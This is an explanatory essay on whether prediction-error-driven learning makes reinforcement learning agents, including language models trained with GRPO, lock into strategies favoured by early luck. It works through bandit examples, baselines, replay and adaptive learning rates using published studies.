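# Do surprise-driven learning signals make agents overcommit to lucky early strategies?

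## What does it mean to learn from surprise, and what counts as overcommitting?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well they turned out. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers have trained board-game players, robot controllers and large language models this way. With most of their methods, the agent learns the most from unexpected outcomes, so early luck can change its behaviour a lot. Whether the change lasts depends on what the agent learns afterwards and whether it ever tries anything else.

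### A choice between two slot machines

Suppose an agent faces two slot machines. The left one pays one coin on 40% of pulls and the right one on 60%, but the agent doesn't know these rates. For each machine it keeps a value estimate, V, a running forecast of the coins a pull will bring. Exploitation means pulling the machine with the higher estimate, which is all a greedy agent does. Exploration means pulling the other machine to learn more about it.

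After each pull the agent corrects its estimate for the machine it pulled:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome the agent received and the outcome it expected. "Surprise" means prediction error unless otherwise stated.

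Let both estimates start at 0 and let α be 0.2. The agent happens to try the left machine first, and it pays 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so the estimate rises to 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. On the second pull, the left machine pays nothing. The prediction error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the estimate falls to 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. The rule has worked as intended, but the estimate for the right machine is still 0, so a greedy agent pulls left again. Each further loss lowers the left machine's estimate by only a fifth of its current value, so it never reaches 0 and the agent never tries the right machine, which is the better one.

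This is lock-in, or "overcommitting" as the term is used here. It means keeping a strategy that early chance favoured although a better one was available. This agent loses 0.2 coins per pull on average, or about 200 coins over a thousand pulls. With three pulls left, it would lose almost nothing, and keeping the strategy could even be sensible.

The prediction errors in the example were accurate about the left machine but gave the agent no information about the right one, because an agent computes an error only for what it tries. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that exploitation generally corrects overestimates, since the agent takes the action and gets less than it expected, while only exploration can correct underestimates. Surprise therefore protects an agent fairly well from staying with a bad option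 after a lucky start, but poorly from neglecting a good option that started unluckily or was never tried.

### Longer tasks and direct changes to the policy

In most tasks the reward comes many steps after the actions that earned it. Agents deal with the delay by using their own forecasts as stand-ins for the final result. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the prediction error computed from one step's reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

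δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent moves from state s to state s′, and γ, from 0 to 1, discounts later rewards. In a maze with a coin at the exit and γ = 1, suppose an agent steps from a junction with an estimated value of 0.5 to a corridor with an estimated value of 0.8 and receives no reward. The TD error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the estimate for the junction goes up. This surprise comes entirely from the agent's own estimates. If the 0.8 is based on one lucky run, the junction's estimate has also risen because of that luck.

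Other methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising an action's probability in proportion to the reward that followed. When all rewards are positive, this reinforces every action the agent tries. If both slot machines paid an extra coin on every pull, each pull would make the agent more likely to choose the same machine again, whichever one it was. An update is committal if it raises the probability of the action the agent just sampled, whether or not that action was good. The usual correction is to subtract a baseline, the expected reward, before updating the policy. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the action did than the baseline. The advantage is also a prediction error, but it is used to change the policy instead of a forecast.

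### The same quantities in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to this process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward typically arrives once, at the end. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies that reward by checking the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code.

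Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RLVR method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the group's average reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. If seven are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.125. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one. If all eight answers succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

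*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) explicitly treats this kind of training as a contextual bandit problem, a slot-machine problem in which the agent sees a cue (the prompt) before each choice.

Studies in this literature often measure entropy and pass@k. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over its choices, and is calculated as −Σ p log p over those choices. An even split between the two slot machines has an entropy of 1 bit, while a policy that pulls the left one 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@10 of about 0.65. If the model always wrote the same answer, pass@1 and pass@10 would be equal, so a rising pass@1 with a stagnant or falling pass@k suggests that training has narrowed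 the range of answers.

Entropy over tokens is a crude measure of commitment because it can be high even when a model has committed completely to one approach. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can produce many variations of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy.

### Four places where surprise enters training

The most familiar way to learn from surprise is to update in response to a prediction error. The sign of the error sets the direction of the change, and its size multiplied by the learning rate sets how large the change is.

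Surprise can also determine which past experiences an agent learns from. Many agents store experience in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it. (On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy.) Under prioritized replay, the agent draws an experience more often when its prediction error was large, so a single lucky win can be used in many updates. Replay itself need not distort learning. In one experiment, *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* kept each batch at 32 prompts with eight answers each and replaced four, six or seven of the eight fresh answers with replayed ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pass@1 curves during training overlapped with those from entirely fresh answers, for models from three families. Any added risk from prioritized replay would therefore have to come from favoring experiences with large errors.

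The third place is the reward, where "surprise" has a different meaning. A curiosity bonus is extra reward for reaching what the agent could not predict or has rarely seen. It is based on observation surprise, a mismatch between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. The prediction error discussed so far is reward surprise, which means the reward was better or worse than expected. Observation surprise can continue without reward surprise. For example, the lights on a slot machine may flash randomly forever, but if the machine pays exactly one coin every time, it produces no reward surprise once the agent has learned its value.

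Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on observation surprise alone, with no reward for reaching goals or catching butterflies. Surprise-seeking agents received a reward of −log p for reaching a state, where p is the probability of that state given the states seen so far. A state with probability 0.5 earns about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 earns about 4.6. Surprise-avoiding agents received the same quantity with the sign reversed. In a static maze, the surprise-seeking agent learned to find the goal, while the surprise-avoiding agent stood still. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, which made the scene more predictable, while the surprise-seeking agent left them flying. Seeking observation surprise can thus lead an agent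 towards a good strategy or away from one, depending on where the environment is unpredictable.

Finally, surprise can set the learning rate. The clearest example among these sources is a human experiment in *Novelty is not surprise*, by Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues. Twelve participants searched for a goal image by clicking through ten others, with four buttons at each. The first search took 118 actions on average, and the next four took fewer than 20 each. Then the researchers swapped two of the images without warning. The next search took 68 actions on average. Participants kept the moves that still worked and quickly relearned those at the swapped positions. To explain this, the researchers needed a model in which an unexpected observation raised the learning rate for both the person's picture of the environment and the values they assigned to actions.

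In that model, surprise makes a habit easier to change. The model was fitted to twelve people, so it shows that the mechanism can work this way but gives little evidence about how often artificial agents have it. Xu and colleagues also separate surprise from novelty, which depends on how rarely a person has seen something. The empty space where a fridge stood is novel but unsurprising to someone who knew the fridge was away for repair. Novelty-seeking fitted participants' early exploration better than surprise-seeking did, which is a reason to check which of the two any curiosity bonus rewards.

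### Three failures that look alike

An agent that repeats one strategy for a million steps may have stopped sampling the alternatives, as in the slot-machine case. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) makes the more general point that a learner may converge to a poor policy if it does not sample many diverse state-action pairs. It also argues that the shape of the optimization problem makes policy optimization hard, and that noise in the updates is not necessarily the main obstacle. A poor final policy is therefore weak evidence that the agent was unlucky.

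The problem may instead be optimization, meaning that the agent has good data but can't learn from it, so more exploration would not help much. Berseth (2025) notes in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that deep reinforcement learning has to compress experience into a network for later use. Primacy bias, in which a network overfits to its early experience and learns worse afterwards, is one such optimization problem.

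Settling on one strategy early may also do no harm. If both slot machines paid 60%, an agent that settled on the left one by chance would have lost nothing. Many real tasks have similar ties, and a language model that GRPO has narrowed to one of several correct answers can resemble this case. By the definition above, the model has not overcommitted if the discarded answers were no better. It may still have lost flexibility that a score on the original task won't measure, since a second method may become useful if the task changes.

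### What evidence would tell them apart

The basic tool is a set of runs that differ only in their seed, the random numbers that start a training run. Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018) cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning methods "can be highly stochastic and variant in nature", so a single run is very little evidence about luck. If the runs end with different strategies, equal scores suggest a tie. Lock-in is suggested when the scores differ and early outcomes predict which strategy a run ends with. If every run ends with the same poor strategy, the cause is probably the task or the method rather than early chance.

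Comparing random seeds alone cannot show whether a stuck agent lacks the right data or is unable to learn from it. Researchers can test this by training the stuck agent on a successful agent's experience. If it recovers, it had lacked the right experience. Continued failure is harder to interpret, as Ostrovski and colleagues showed. They paired two agents with the same architecture but different initial weights. Only the active agent played Atari games, but both trained on the same batches from its replay buffer, in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active one.

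The researchers traced the failure mainly to actions that were rare in the data. The passive network extrapolated wrongly to those actions, sometimes valued them too highly, and could not correct its estimates by trying them. In a harsher version of the experiment, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and let the copy learn only from the original's play. Although the copy began with the same weights, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Additional updates made passive agents worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the agents' training data came from their own play, and it disappeared when half did.

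Simply replacing a stuck agent's data with another agent's can therefore make a healthy network look damaged. In a fair test, the stuck agent collects some of its training data itself, and a freshly initialised network trains on the same data for comparison. If only the fresh network learns, earlier training damaged the old one. If both learn, the old agent had only lacked the data.

None of this yet shows that learning from surprise causes lock-in. Even with a much smaller learning rate, the greedy agent at the slot machines would still have got stuck, because the problem was how it chose between machines. To show that a surprise-driven signal causes lock-in, an experiment has to change only that signal, for example by comparing prioritized with uniform replay over the same seeds, and count how many runs end on the worse strategy.

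The task also has to allow the methods to score differently. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two control tasks that show why. On CliffWalking, a simple navigation problem, on-policy training, standard prioritized replay and the paper's own variant all converged to the best possible score. Standard prioritized replay had dropped as low as −17 at step 140 before recovering, so a comparison at that step would have made a temporary instability look lasting. On GSM8K, the model already solved 93 to 95% of the problems before training, and all three methods finished with similar scores near the maximum.

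## Can early luck alone trap a learner that tracks average rewards?

The greedy agent in the first slot-machine example never tried the better machine. An agent that pulls each machine once avoids that problem, but it still has only a very small sample from each. Suppose machine A pays one coin with probability 0.5 and machine B pays one with probability 0.6. The agent tries each once, then always picks the machine with the higher average so far. If the averages are equal, it picks either with probability 0.5.

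### One pull of each

| First pulls | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A pays, B doesn't | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The agent takes A forever |
| B pays, A doesn't | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | The agent takes B forever |
| Neither pays | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The agent tosses coins until one option pays, then keeps that one |
| Both pay | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Either option can win out |

In the first row, A starts with an average of 1 and B with an average of 0. However often A fails after that, its average over n pulls is at least 1/n, which is above 0. The agent therefore never pulls B, so B's average stays at 0.

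In the third row, A pays first about 45% of the time, which adds another 0.09 to the probability of being trapped. Early luck alone therefore traps at least 29% of these agents on the worse option, not counting any from the last row. For as long as it plays, each trapped agent earns on average 0.1 fewer coins per pull than it would by always taking the best option. This running shortfall is called regret.

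The trap is less likely when the options' payout probabilities are far apart. If B paid with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, the first row would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A trapped agent would lose 0.8 coins per pull. Averaged over all agents, however, the loss from that row would be 0.008 coins per pull, compared with 0.02 in the original example.

Replacing the average with a constant learning rate doesn't help if both estimates start at 0, for the same reason as in the first slot-machine example. If they start at 0.5 and the rate is 0.2, the first pulls move A to 0.6 and B to 0.4. Two losses in a row then lower A to 0.384, so the agent goes back to B. Under a constant rate, A's estimate never settles, and a long enough losing streak will eventually push it below any positive estimate for B. The agent returns to B because of noise in A's results, without learning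 anything new about B, and it can later abandon B in the same way.

Occasional random choice deals with the problem more directly. If the agent picks at random on one pull in ten, B gets at least one pull in twenty. After k extra pulls, B's average is about 0.6k/(k + 1), which passes 0.5 at the sixth. A trapped agent therefore typically needs about 120 pulls to find its mistake. After that, it still pulls A one time in twenty, which loses it 0.005 coins per pull on average, far less than the 0.1 it was losing.

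### More samples at the start

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) lists another common fix, which is to try every option several times before becoming greedy. This looks very effective if the only danger is that B fails on every early try, because the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, with four tries and about 10⁻⁴⁰ with a hundred.

But B doesn't have to fail every time. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of customers who each read all the earlier reviews and buy whichever of two products has the better average. Together the customers behave like one greedy agent. The paper proves that if each product starts with N₀ reviews and the gap in quality is no larger than about 1/√N₀, the chance that nobody ever buys the better product again is at least of order 1/√N₀. For a gap of 0.1, this covers up to roughly a hundred starting reviews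 per product. Going from four reviews to a hundred lowers the bound by a factor of only about five. With much larger numbers of reviews, the bound falls exponentially.

The proof combines two independent events. The better product's early average has to land somewhat below its true value, and the worse product's average must never drop below a threshold slightly under its own true value. The worse product therefore doesn't need good luck, as long as it avoids a bad run.

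The same lower bound applies if customers are cautious about uncertainty and mark down products with few reviews, but optimism about such products reduces the risk.

Early luck can still trap a group whose members choose several times and have their own reasons to experiment, as real decision-makers often do. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) gave each customer a short run of choices, a small cost for each purchase and the option of skipping. Customers could test a product early in their run and benefit later. For any fixed length of run, the group still had a positive chance of abandoning the better product, because once a product's record is bad enough, testing it isn't worthwhile for someone with only a few choices left.

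Greedy learning can succeed when results for one option reveal something about another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when this happens for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. Suppose the agent knows that the two payout rates add up to 1.1. Once it learns that A pays 0.5, it can deduce that B pays 0.6, so it switches. Without that knowledge, A's results are equally consistent with a world where B pays only 0.2. The paper calls such an alternative a decoy and proves that if one exists, a greedy agent that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of staying on the wrong option forever.

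That chance may be tiny, and the large experiments that Slivkins and colleagues cite gave mixed results, with greedy methods doing well in some settings. Having many good options also helps. If dozens are nearly as good as the best, a greedy agent quickly settles on one of them while a more careful method is still testing the rest. Settling on an option that good hardly counts as lock-in by the definition used here.

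### Bad luck on the better option

Exploitation corrects overestimates but not underestimates, so the effect of early luck depends on which option it changes. Suppose the agent has accurately estimated B's average reward at 0.6, but a lucky first pull has put its estimate for A at 1. It chooses A until that estimate, drifting towards 0.5, falls below 0.6, and then it returns to B. Now suppose the agent has accurately estimated A's average reward at 0.5, but an unlucky first pull has put its estimate for B at 0. It keeps choosing A, so it never gets the rewards from B that would correct the estimate.

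Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. A learner that repeats its successes will tend to reject new or variable options after a poor first result, even if it doesn't dislike risk itself.

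A learner can develop this bias without giving up an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has drawn. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

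If the first two payoffs average +1, the learner draws ten more, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it draws only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. A bad start therefore affects the final average more than a good one does. The resulting bias is five times as large when payoffs are five times as variable. It comes from the sampling rule, since it disappears if sampling goes on long enough and reverses if the learner samples more after bad results than after good ones.

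Denrell also proved that the bias survives under a constant learning rate. A Bayesian learner, which weighs its prior beliefs and each sample correctly, does better but doesn't avoid the bias entirely. Its beliefs are right on average across all the options it might face. But if payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, and the learner samples promising options more often, most such learners end up with a belief below the prior average, while a minority with high estimates makes up the difference.

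Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the hot stove effect, because one bad result does less to drive the learner away. But Denrell and March point out that such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

### When giving up on the better option is optimal

Economists had shown by the 1970s that sophisticated learners can fall into the trap too. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he found that even a seller following the best possible policy is not certain to learn the truth about demand. This outcome became known as incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a much broader class of bandit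 problems.

The result depends on discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each coin is worth 0.9 times the one before it, a permanent switch from A to B is worth at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 coin. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth up to 10 coins. After enough bad results from B, the expected loss from another test exceeds the expected gain, and a perfectly rational agent stops testing B. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) says there is always some chance that the decision-maker "optimally settles for an objectively suboptimal arm". *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that without discounting, the corresponding optimal rule does learn completely.

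An agent can get stuck on the worse option without having made a mistake. Whether its behaviour was reasonable depends on what it knew and how much it valued future rewards. An observer who knows both payout rates can see the loss, but the agent could have discovered it only by giving up some expected immediate reward to test more.

A short-sighted seller can also stop learning while it still has plenty of customers. In one example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5. A seller that puts a probability of two-thirds on the second formula calculates that 1 is the best price for the next customer. It charges 1 and about half the customers buy, as both formulas predict, so its beliefs never change. But the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula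 and 1.33 under the second, so the seller forgoes between 6 and 8% of its possible revenue.

This seller still gets prediction errors, because the forecast was a 0.5 chance of a sale and each customer either buys or doesn't. But the seller can't use those errors to tell which of the two explanations is correct. Two proposed changes to the policy keep the expected total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. A policy that avoids uninformative prices identifies the correct explanation exponentially fast.

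### Giving good surprises more weight

So far the agent has treated good and bad surprises alike. Germain Lefebvre, Stefano Palminteri and other psychologists have described human choices with a model that has two learning rates, α₊ for outcomes better than expected and α₋ for outcomes worse than expected. If an option pays one coin with probability p, its estimate hovers around the point where upward and downward corrections balance:

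V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

With equal rates this is p. With α₊ = 0.3 and α₋ = 0.1, the estimate for A settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the estimate for B settles around 0.82 instead of 0.6 if the agent keeps sampling it.

The inflation applies only to the option the agent chooses, so it can entrench a poor choice. An agent that has settled on A at 0.75 would ignore B even if it had correctly estimated B at 0.6. The agent also needs more losses before it switches. If both estimates start at 0.5 again, and A wins on its first pull while B loses on its first, equal rates of 0.2 leave B at 0.4. Once A has come down to its usual 0.5, two straight losses are enough to send the agent back to B. With the unequal rates, B is at 0.45 and A stays around 0.75, so switching takes five straight losses.

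The same stickiness is useful to an agent that has already found B, because a short losing streak no longer drives it away. Unequal learning rates can also make options easier to tell apart when rewards are rare. If the true reward rates are 0.1 and 0.2, the estimates settle around 0.25 and 0.43, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.18. If the true reward rates are 0.8 and 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.04. The learning rates also change how much the estimates fluctuate, so a wider gap doesn't guarantee better choices. These effects don't help an agent that has stopped sampling one of the options.

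Reversing the weights lowers the agent's estimate of its current option, so the agent switches sooner. But this also worsens the hot stove effect, because a bad first result lowers the estimate of a good option even more.

### Learning faster after a large surprise

The learning rate can also depend on the size of recent errors, whatever their sign. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed a rule of this kind for animal learning in 1980. A common version is

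α ← η|δ| + (1 − η)α

where δ is the latest prediction error and η sets how quickly the rate responds to it.

In a stable world, this rule can keep changing the estimate in response to noise. Option A pays either 0 or 1, so an agent that correctly expects 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 every time. These errors keep the learning rate around 0.5 although there is nothing left to learn. At a fixed rate of 0.5, the estimate would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 0.08 at a rate of 0.05.

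The rule is much more useful when payoffs really change, because the agent quickly lowers its estimate of an option that has stopped paying. For example, say an option has long paid 90% of the time, so the agent's estimate is 0.9 and its learning rate has settled at 0.18. If the option then stops paying, a fixed rate of 0.18 would leave the estimate at about 0.50 after three losses. The surprise-driven rate, with η = 0.5, brings it down to about 0.12.

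A good learner would respond strongly to surprises that signal a change and weakly to flukes. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, tested whether people can do this. Thirty-nine participants played a video game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per trial. Before each shot, they placed a shield on the circle where they expected the ball to land. In some blocks the cannon kept its aim for a while and then swung to a new random direction, so a very unexpected shot meant the aim had changed. In other blocks the aim drifted slowly, and an occasional ball landed at a random place that didn't affect later shots.

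The researchers measured how far each participant moved the shield after each error. Surprise had no consistent effect across the two kinds of block (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03), but its effect depended strongly on the kind of block (interaction coefficient 0.71, standard error 0.07). Participants learned more from surprising shots when the aim could jump, and less when such shots were flukes. The P300, a brain response seen as a change in scalp voltage beginning about 300 milliseconds after an event, was larger after both kinds of surprise. A larger P300 predicted more learning in blocks where the aim could jump and less in blocks where surprising shots were flukes.

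Participants had practised with the cannon in view, so the experiment shows that people can adjust to a setting they have been prepared for, but not how well they would work out an unfamiliar one. The game also differed from the slot machines because participants saw where every ball landed, wherever they had put the shield. A greedy agent sees results only for the option it takes. If A collapses, a surprise-driven learning rate gets the agent off A sooner, but if B improves from 0.6 to 0.9 while the agent is taking A, the agent isn't surprised and its learning rate doesn't increase. In Xu and colleagues' task, the swapped images lay on the route participants already followed, so they were very likely to notice the change.

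## Why do policy-gradient methods commit to what they happened to sample?

A greedy agent gets stuck when early payouts are misleading, but a policy-gradient agent can get stuck even if every machine pays the same amount on every pull. It chooses actions at random, and some versions of the update make it more likely to repeat the action it just chose.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, the numbers θ that determine its probabilities. After each action, the update is

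θ ← θ + α(r − b)∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, r is the reward and b is the baseline. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, points in the direction of parameter change that raises this action's probability fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction if r is above b, making the action more likely, and in the opposite direction if r is below b.

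In a bandit problem, the parameters are usually one preference for each machine, or "arm". The softmax rule makes an arm's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. The update adds α(r − b)(1 − π(a)) to the preference for the arm the agent just pulled. The factor 1 − π(a) shrinks the steps as the agent becomes more certain.

Suppose the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. With a baseline of 0.5, pulling the worse arm gives r − b = −0.5, so the agent becomes less likely to pull it again. With a baseline of −1, the same pull gives r − b = 1, so the agent becomes more likely to pull it, even though it earned nothing. Pulling the better arm gives r − b = 2, which reinforces it more strongly, but every update is now committal, meaning it makes the agent more likely to repeat whichever arm it pulled.

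The baseline doesn't change the average update. Lowering it adds an extra push towards whichever arm the agent samples, but these pushes cancel out when averaged over all the arms it might have sampled. A single run, however, samples one arm at a time, and each sample changes the probabilities for the next. A run that begins with a few pulls of the worse arm may never make the pulls that would have cancelled the extra pushes towards that arm.

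### How an arm that pays nothing can win

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies this two-armed bandit with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. With softmax probabilities, this amounts to dividing the step by the probability of the sampled arm, so the steps no longer shrink as the agent becomes more certain.

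The policy needs only one parameter here. The probability of the better arm is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p approaches 1 as θ rises and 0 as θ falls. With a baseline of −1, pulling the better arm raises θ by 2α/p, and pulling the worse arm lowers it by α/(1 − p). The average change is

p × 2α/p − (1 − p) × α/(1 − p) = α

On average, then, θ moves towards the better arm by the same amount at every step, but individual runs can still go the other way. Chung and colleagues ran the agent 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

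Each pull of the worse arm lowers θ by at least α, so during an unbroken run of such pulls, p shrinks exponentially. The chance that the run never ends is the product of all the successive values of 1 − p. These approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product stays above zero. The paper gives a lower bound on this chance for a starting value θ₀ of 0 or less:

(1 − e^(θ₀)) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

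For θ₀ = −1, α = 0.5 and b = −1, the agent starts with a 27% chance of pulling the better arm, and the formula gives 0.632 × 0.777², or about 0.38. The proof makes a small error by replacing a sum with an integral that starts one step too late. Correcting this changes the bound to (1 − e^(θ₀))^(1 + 1/(α|b|)), which is 0.632³, or about 0.25. Multiplying out the actual probabilities gives about 0.48, so the printed figure of 0.38 is a true lower bound in this example, although the printed proof doesn't establish it.

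An agent that starts with even odds can still commit to the worse arm. If it pulls that arm first, its first step is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which takes θ from 0 to −1. It then has the same 48% chance of never pulling the better arm, so from an even start the chance of pulling only the worse arm forever is about 24%. This doesn't depend on a misleading reward, because the worse arm gives zero reward on every pull.

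### Less noise can make things worse

The textbook reason for using a baseline is to reduce the variance of the updates, meaning how much they differ from one sample to the next. That suggests choosing the baseline that minimizes it. This works perfectly in the two-armed problem, where the minimum-variance baseline, 1 − p, makes both arms produce exactly the same step towards the better one.

Chung and colleagues found that the minimum-variance baseline can fail with three arms. The arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose them with probabilities of roughly 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Some runs settled permanently on the arm that paid 0.7. The researchers then shifted the baseline by 0.5 in each direction. Both shifts produced equally noisy updates, because variance depends only on how far the baseline is from the minimum-variance value. More runs settled on the wrong arm with the lower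 baseline, while all runs reached the best arm with the higher one.

The difference comes from the sign of the update. If the baseline is 0.5 when the agent pulls the 0.7 arm, r − b is 0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to pull that second-best arm again. If the baseline is 0.85, the same pull gives −0.15, and the arm becomes less likely. Pulling the worst arm gives −0.85 and pulling the best gives 0.15, so every possible pull makes the best arm more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that any baseline between the best and second-best rewards guarantees that the agent settles on the best arm in this bandit, although the variance is higher. With the minimum-variance baseline, the agent has a positive probability of failing to do so. An agent can't simply choose the safe baseline, because it would have to know the two highest rewards in advance.

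The starting probabilities also matter. When all three arms began with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline did very well, while the baseline shifted down by 0.5 still sometimes failed. Raising the baseline isn't always better. If it is above every reward, the agent becomes less likely to repeat any arm it tries, including the best one, and never settles on an arm.

### How fast is too fast?

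In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general test. It measures how quickly the total probability of all other actions would shrink if an agent were forced to sample the same action forever. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^c after t updates, the method's committal rate for the action is c. A method that never changes its policy has a rate of 0. If the probability shrinks exponentially, it eventually falls faster than 1/t^c for any c, so the rate is infinite.

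The dividing line is a decay rate of 1/t. If the agent's probability of trying something else is 1/t at step t, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the probability is 1/t², the sum is finite, and the agent may never try anything else. Starting at t = 2, the chance that it never does is exactly one half.

Mei and colleagues proved that a method is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 because its steps shrink. The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate when rewards are positive. A low rate doesn't guarantee success, since a method that never updates also has a low rate but never improves.

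Unlike the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient can fail when the agent has to sample, but the steps that make it risky also make it fast. If the agent could calculate the exact average update instead, both methods would reach the best policy, and the natural gradient would get there exponentially fast. The ordinary gradient's shortfall in expected reward would shrink only like 1/t, so cutting it by a factor of ten would take about ten times as many updates.

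Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, those that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one worse action. Such a method can't both be certain to reach the best policy and have some chance of settling on a single action faster than 1/t. Avoiding the trade-off requires treating good and bad actions differently from the start, as the baseline between the top two rewards does.

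Mei and colleagues also use this result to explain why practical algorithms depend so much on the random seed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, is based on the natural gradient, so they conclude that some seeds are bound to fail. This may be part of the explanation, but PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and they leave the effect of such limits open. PPO implementations also normally subtract an estimated value baseline, which changes the committal rate considerably.

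### What subtracting the expectation changes

A value baseline is the expected reward under the current policy. Subtracting it turns reward into surprise, which protects the natural policy gradient against overcommitting to the actions it happened to sample.

Suppose the agent in the three-armed bandit has drifted to 98% on the 0.7 arm, with 1% on each of the others. Without a baseline, each further pull of the 0.7 arm adds 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71, to its preference, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the baseline is the expected reward, 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.696, the same pull adds only 0.004/0.98, or about 0.004, because the reward is barely higher than expected. If the agent happens to pull the best arm, the advantage is 0.304, and dividing by that arm's probability of 0.01 gives a step of about 30.

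*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this effect is enough to guarantee that the agent eventually reaches the best arm. As the policy concentrates on one action, the expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks at least as fast as the total probability of the other actions. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to exactly 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance can't explain this result.

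Even when an agent is certain to settle on the best arm eventually, it can take a long time to get there. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent chose among 20 arms with very noisy rewards. The best arm had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, and the agent started with an 88% probability of choosing the second best. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best arm.

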